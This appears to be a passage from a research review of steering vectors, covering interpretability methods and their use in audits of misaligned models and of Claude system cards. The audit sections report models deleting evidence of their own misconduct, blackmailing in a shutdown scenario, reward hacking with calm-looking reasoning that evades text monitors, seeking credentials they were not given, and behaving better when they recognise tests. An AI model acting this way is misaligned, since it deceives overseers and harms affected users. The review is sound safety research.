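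Researchers can test an explanation causally by changing a few words, reconstructing activations from the old and new versions, and using the difference as a steering vector. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit and its rhymes in the explanation with a mouse and its rhymes. Steering with this vector changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

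### Writing text that activates a direction

Another method produces examples instead of explanations. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to receive a direction v and write a text x that activates it. They call this copy a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). It first learned from activations paired with the texts that had produced them, and from sparse autoencoder directions paired with texts that strongly activate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the highest cosine at any token:

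s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the activation of the unmodified model at token t. Anyone with access to that model can check a text by running it through and measuring the cosine. For activations held out from training, the best of 64 generated texts reached a cosine of 0.87 after subtracting the average activation. The best match in 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether these tools could identify the concepts behind steering vectors. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench and optimised vectors for 119 persona behaviours. A judge model then read each tool's output and chose the concept from ten options.

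| What the judge read | AxBench concepts | Persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Eight MAEM texts | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Eight explanations from a natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| A summary of the top ten J-lens words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Eight closest passages of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Eight texts from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Eight texts from an untrained copy of the model | 19.5% | 13.2% |

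The first two methods did about equally well, and both did significantly better than the word lists and web text. Since the MAEM had never trained on steering vectors, this is good evidence that a difference in means usually contains the concept its examples share.

Even if the judge chooses the right concept from the ten options, the vector may also contain something else. If half of a vector encoded the answer letter, the judge would probably still choose the right concept, because none of the options would mention letters. A stricter test could have the judge describe everything it finds in vectors deliberately contaminated with an unrelated topic, like those of Xenos and colleagues.

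The tools may also miss content that has no theme. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small finetuning changes to the model, each responding to one trigger that a single direction detects. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins, 69% of the MAEM's texts named it, using whichever sign of the direction worked better. None named the trigger when it was a three-digit code. Answer letters, one of the most common contaminants in steering vectors, may be more like codes than themes, so a MAEM could miss them.

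### Asking the model what researchers injected

A more direct approach is to add a vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected concept. Lindsey tried this in 2025 with Claude models, which could sometimes name the concept. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) describe the reliability as low, and they finetuned seven open models to detect injected concepts more reliably.

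For each concept, such as London, the researchers took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about London" and subtracted the average activation for 152 neutral words. They trained the models on 500 concepts and included examples with random vectors, no vector, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
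|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In this test, none of the trained models falsely reported an injection. But in another test, which varied where in the prompt the researchers added the vector, Gemma did so in 4% to 6% of cases. It also reported an injected concept for 6% of random vectors of the same length. When the prompt suggested a different concept, Gemma still named the injected one 89% of the time.

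The models detected vectors made by other methods only if those vectors resembled the training vectors, so they had not learned to detect steering in general. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors from methods whose average cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9% from methods with an average below 0.3. A model's failure to detect a vector is therefore weak evidence about what the vector contains.

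A model's report that something was injected is also weak evidence of which concept the vector represents. In Gemma, the changes caused by different vectors moved towards a shared direction, with their average cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. The model's "yes" seems to depend on this shared component, so only the concept it names can serve as a check on the vector's content.

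The training lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%. Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Vectors that push towards wrong answers to factual questions succeeded in 39.6% of trials on the trained Gemma model, up from 14.1% on the original. This comparison may overstate the loss of resistance, because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as the targeted wrong one.

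### A concept or a set of words

We would expect a model to name an injected concept correctly if the vector matched a concept the model has, but a vector that only made certain words more likely could have the same effect. For example, a vector that promotes "London" may lead a trained model to name London because that word is now likely. The J-lens produces only a list of words, yet ten words were enough to identify 85% of the AxBench concepts.

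The word lists did worse on persona behaviours, at 71%, against 84% to 86% for the methods that produce sentences. This could mean that the persona vectors contain more than a tendency towards certain words, or that the judge did better with sentences because it had more text to read.

Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, used the J-lens in reverse to build steering vectors from words alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, these vectors worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were unreliable for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture. The experiment was informal and used one small model, but it suggests that promoting words can be enough to change a model's style, though perhaps not a disposition.

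A better test makes the model respond in words unrelated to the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the explanation of one activation to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Steering with the resulting vector made odd answers much more common and worked better than steering with a random vector. Promoting the word "penalty" would not directly make an odd number more likely, so the vector probably changed how the model represented the reward.

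It is less clear that the vector represented a penalty. The model always gave odd numbers when there was no reward, so a vector that weakened its representation of the reward would have had the same effect. Asking for any number, odd or even, would help distinguish these explanations, because a penalty should make even numbers rarer than they are with no incentive. The original effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

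The harmfulness experiment by Zhao and colleagues has a similar strength, because the model's answers, "Certainly" or "No", don't describe harm. A comparable test for a stereotype vector would measure decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, where the answer mentions neither the group nor the stereotyped trait.

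## Steering vectors in audits of misaligned and deployed models

Most steering studies use small open models, and nobody knows in advance which features they contain. Audits, which search a model for unwanted behaviour, use steering vectors in two other settings. In one, researchers train a model to misbehave, so they know that it has a problem and which data caused it. In the other, a company examines a commercial model before release, on tasks that resemble real work.

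### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues finetuned models on different datasets and computed a difference-in-means direction between misaligned and aligned answers for each model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had converged on a similar representation of misalignment.

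An incidental feature shared by the models, such as a blunter tone in the misaligned answers, could also produce such cosines, so removing the direction is a better test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing it at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Soligo and colleagues also reported that removing a direction taken from one model reduced misalignment in models finetuned on other data. They cautioned that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a representation with several dimensions.

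The direction may also arise late in the process that leads to misalignment. One of the finetuned models had a rank-one adapter, a small addition that can write only multiples of one fixed vector into the residual stream. That vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the direction from the adapter's output lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%, whereas removing it throughout the model nearly eliminated misalignment. Later layers therefore seem to produce most of the direction from the rest of the adapter's output. Different kinds of finetuning could make different early changes that all lead to this direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the earlier steps by copying the outputs of individual attention heads from a finetuned model into the base model and measuring how much each adds to the direction.

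*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes that the misalignment direction is general. It compares two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, one finetuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. The medical model became less misaligned when its own direction was removed, but significantly more misaligned when the insecure-code model's direction was removed instead. Misalignment also fell significantly when the data format changed from requests for advice to coding or the reverse. The insecure-code direction may thus contain features of code as well as of harm.

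The transfer could also have failed because ablation disturbed the medical model too much. An affine edit that set the component along the insecure-code direction to its average in aligned answers would show whether this was the cause or whether that direction is the wrong one for the medical model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests that finetuning uses directions for characters that the model already had, which could account for both results. Whether two datasets produce similar directions would then depend on whether they evoke similar characters. Persona vectors could help test this by showing which traits each dataset strengthens.

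### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

A commercial model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the evidence for this and lists suppressing that recognition as a possible remedy. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an attempt to suppress it by steering.

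During training, the model became more likely to write that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On prompts that test for misalignment, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity rose most.

The researchers chose ten such features and added four contrastive vectors, each computed from a single pair of prompts. One pair introduced a scenario as fictional in one prompt and real in the other. Another pair described the assistant as being tested in one prompt and having a conversation in the other. They then subtracted each vector at every token position. Their main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

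| Test | Called it a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate with a vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, every vector reduced remarks about testing, but only some led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced the remarks less and led to no misaligned actions. If the researchers ran each random feature on all 100 prompts, they saw no misaligned actions in about 1,000 attempts, so disturbing the model probably doesn't by itself explain a rate of 8%. The control is weaker evidence about the four contrastive vectors, because Anthropic didn't scale those to the same length.

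The 8–9% rate is the highest result from 14 vectors, in scenarios designed to tempt the model, at a strength chosen to maximise the effect without garbling the text. It is therefore not an estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Even this maximum was below the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached without steering. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some but not all of the newer model's good behaviour.

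That conclusion assumes that steering removed most of the model's recognition that it was being tested. In an earlier version of the model, almost every vector eliminated remarks about testing, and misaligned actions then became more common than in the final version, sometimes exceeding Sonnet 4's rate. The final model might also have misbehaved more if steering had suppressed its recognition as thoroughly. But the earlier version occasionally misbehaved even without steering, so it may have been less well aligned.

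Another possibility is that the vectors carry ethical caution as well as recognition of tests. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the contrast pairs contain no references to good or bad behaviour. This is only limited reassurance, because the invented scenarios closely resembled ones used in training. The model may have learned there to be especially careful whenever a text looks artificial, in which case the activation for "this is a test" could include caution even if the prompt contains nothing about ethics.

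In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model deleted them without discussing whether it should. The unsteered model may have recognised the test without saying so, but Anthropic acknowledges that steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. It took 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the activity of four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The features may affect ordinary behaviour, but explain little of the variation in it.

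### Test recognition in the 2026 system cards

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment with a better control. It used one vector for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. The control vectors also came from contrast pairs, but on irrelevant subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. This tested whether any difference between two similar texts would have the same effect.

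Subtracting the three vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more in simulated conversations. Cooperation with users who wanted help causing harm increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic ran these tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the released model may respond differently.

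The same system card also shows how hard it is to tell when a model recognises a test. Explanations from a natural-language autoencoder, together with the model's own remarks, indicated that it recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns in the simulated conversations, usually without saying so. In records of real coding work at Anthropic, the rate was about 0.3%. Anthropic also built a difference in means to detect recognition, but its readings correlated only weakly with the autoencoder's.

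For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had a judge model score what interpretability tools revealed about each simulated conversation. In 43% of conversations, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this recognition changes behaviour. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful, less careful or only more talkative, whereas a steering experiment measures the change in behaviour directly.

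Outsiders can measure something similar by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative. A model might also take the line as a hint to behave well, which is different from working out for itself that it is being tested.

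Researchers can repeat the steering experiments on open models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found activations related to test awareness in several open reasoning models and steered the models towards or away from that awareness. The steering significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models, so results for Claude may not apply to other companies' models.

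### Emotion vectors and misconduct

Anthropic has also studied vectors for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations on the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce the influence of other features, they then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral texts. They stress that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

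The researchers tested the vectors by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They presented each pair in both orders to balance the answer letters. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players, and steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well its projections had tracked the model's preferences.

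Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors influenced the model's actions as well as its choices between described activities. These actions included blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The Decoder reports that adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. With the "desperate" vector added, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed the vector's influence. According to the website Noqta, the model used blackmail in a scenario about shutting it down 22% of the time without steering, and more often with the "desperate" vector.

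A similar experiment on Mythos Preview suggests that calm can make a model less safe. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and had it continue from just before that point. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them rarer, as did persona vectors for traits such as caution. In unsteered sessions, readings for positive emotions were also higher before destructive actions, which suggests that these vectors matter in ordinary use as well.

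The two studies involve different models and different kinds of misconduct, so they don't contradict each other. But an auditor who knew only that a vector represented calm couldn't predict whether adding it would make a model safer.

Adding a vector can sometimes suppress the behaviour it is named after. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Adding a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less because it refused to continue more often. Subtracting the feature also made it search less, but then the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has more effect when the feature is strong. This explanation would also fit the stereotype vectors that made Llama 2 refuse.

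### Using a vector without knowing what it represents

Whether an auditor needs to know what a vector represents depends on the conclusion they want to draw. If subtracting a supposed test-recognition vector makes a model misbehave, while control vectors don't, at least three explanations are possible.

| What subtracting the vector removes | What follows for ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the test | The model may misbehave more in ordinary use than in tests |
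| Ethical caution | Nothing, since the unsteered model still has its caution |
| Some of the ability to reason | Nothing, since steering caused the problem |

Auditors can conclude that tests understate misbehaviour only if the first explanation is right and the vector carries only the model's recognition that it is being tested. They could check this by steering the model on real work, where it almost never thinks it is being tested. Behaviour should hardly change if the vector carries only recognition, because there is little to remove, but it should get worse, as it does in tests, if the vector carries caution or reasoning. An affine edit that sets the component to its average in real work would suit this check better than subtraction, and auditors could use the same edit in the tests.

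Using the same vector to compare versions of a model is also risky. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's training, so a smaller effect in a later version might mean that the vector's role has changed rather than that the model behaves better.

Company audits benefit from long, realistic tasks and access to the most capable models, but outsiders can't repeat them because they lack the models' weights and the vectors. The dispute over emergent misalignment could progress because other researchers could finetune open models and retest the directions. Nobody outside Anthropic can retest its test-recognition vectors. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths in the Sonnet 4.5 audit by trial and error.

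A steering vector can help auditors find failures even if they don't know what it represents. If steering leads a model to delete evidence, auditors can look for a prompt that produces the same action without steering, perhaps by making the scenario more realistic. If they find one, the failure is real, and anyone with access to the model can check it.
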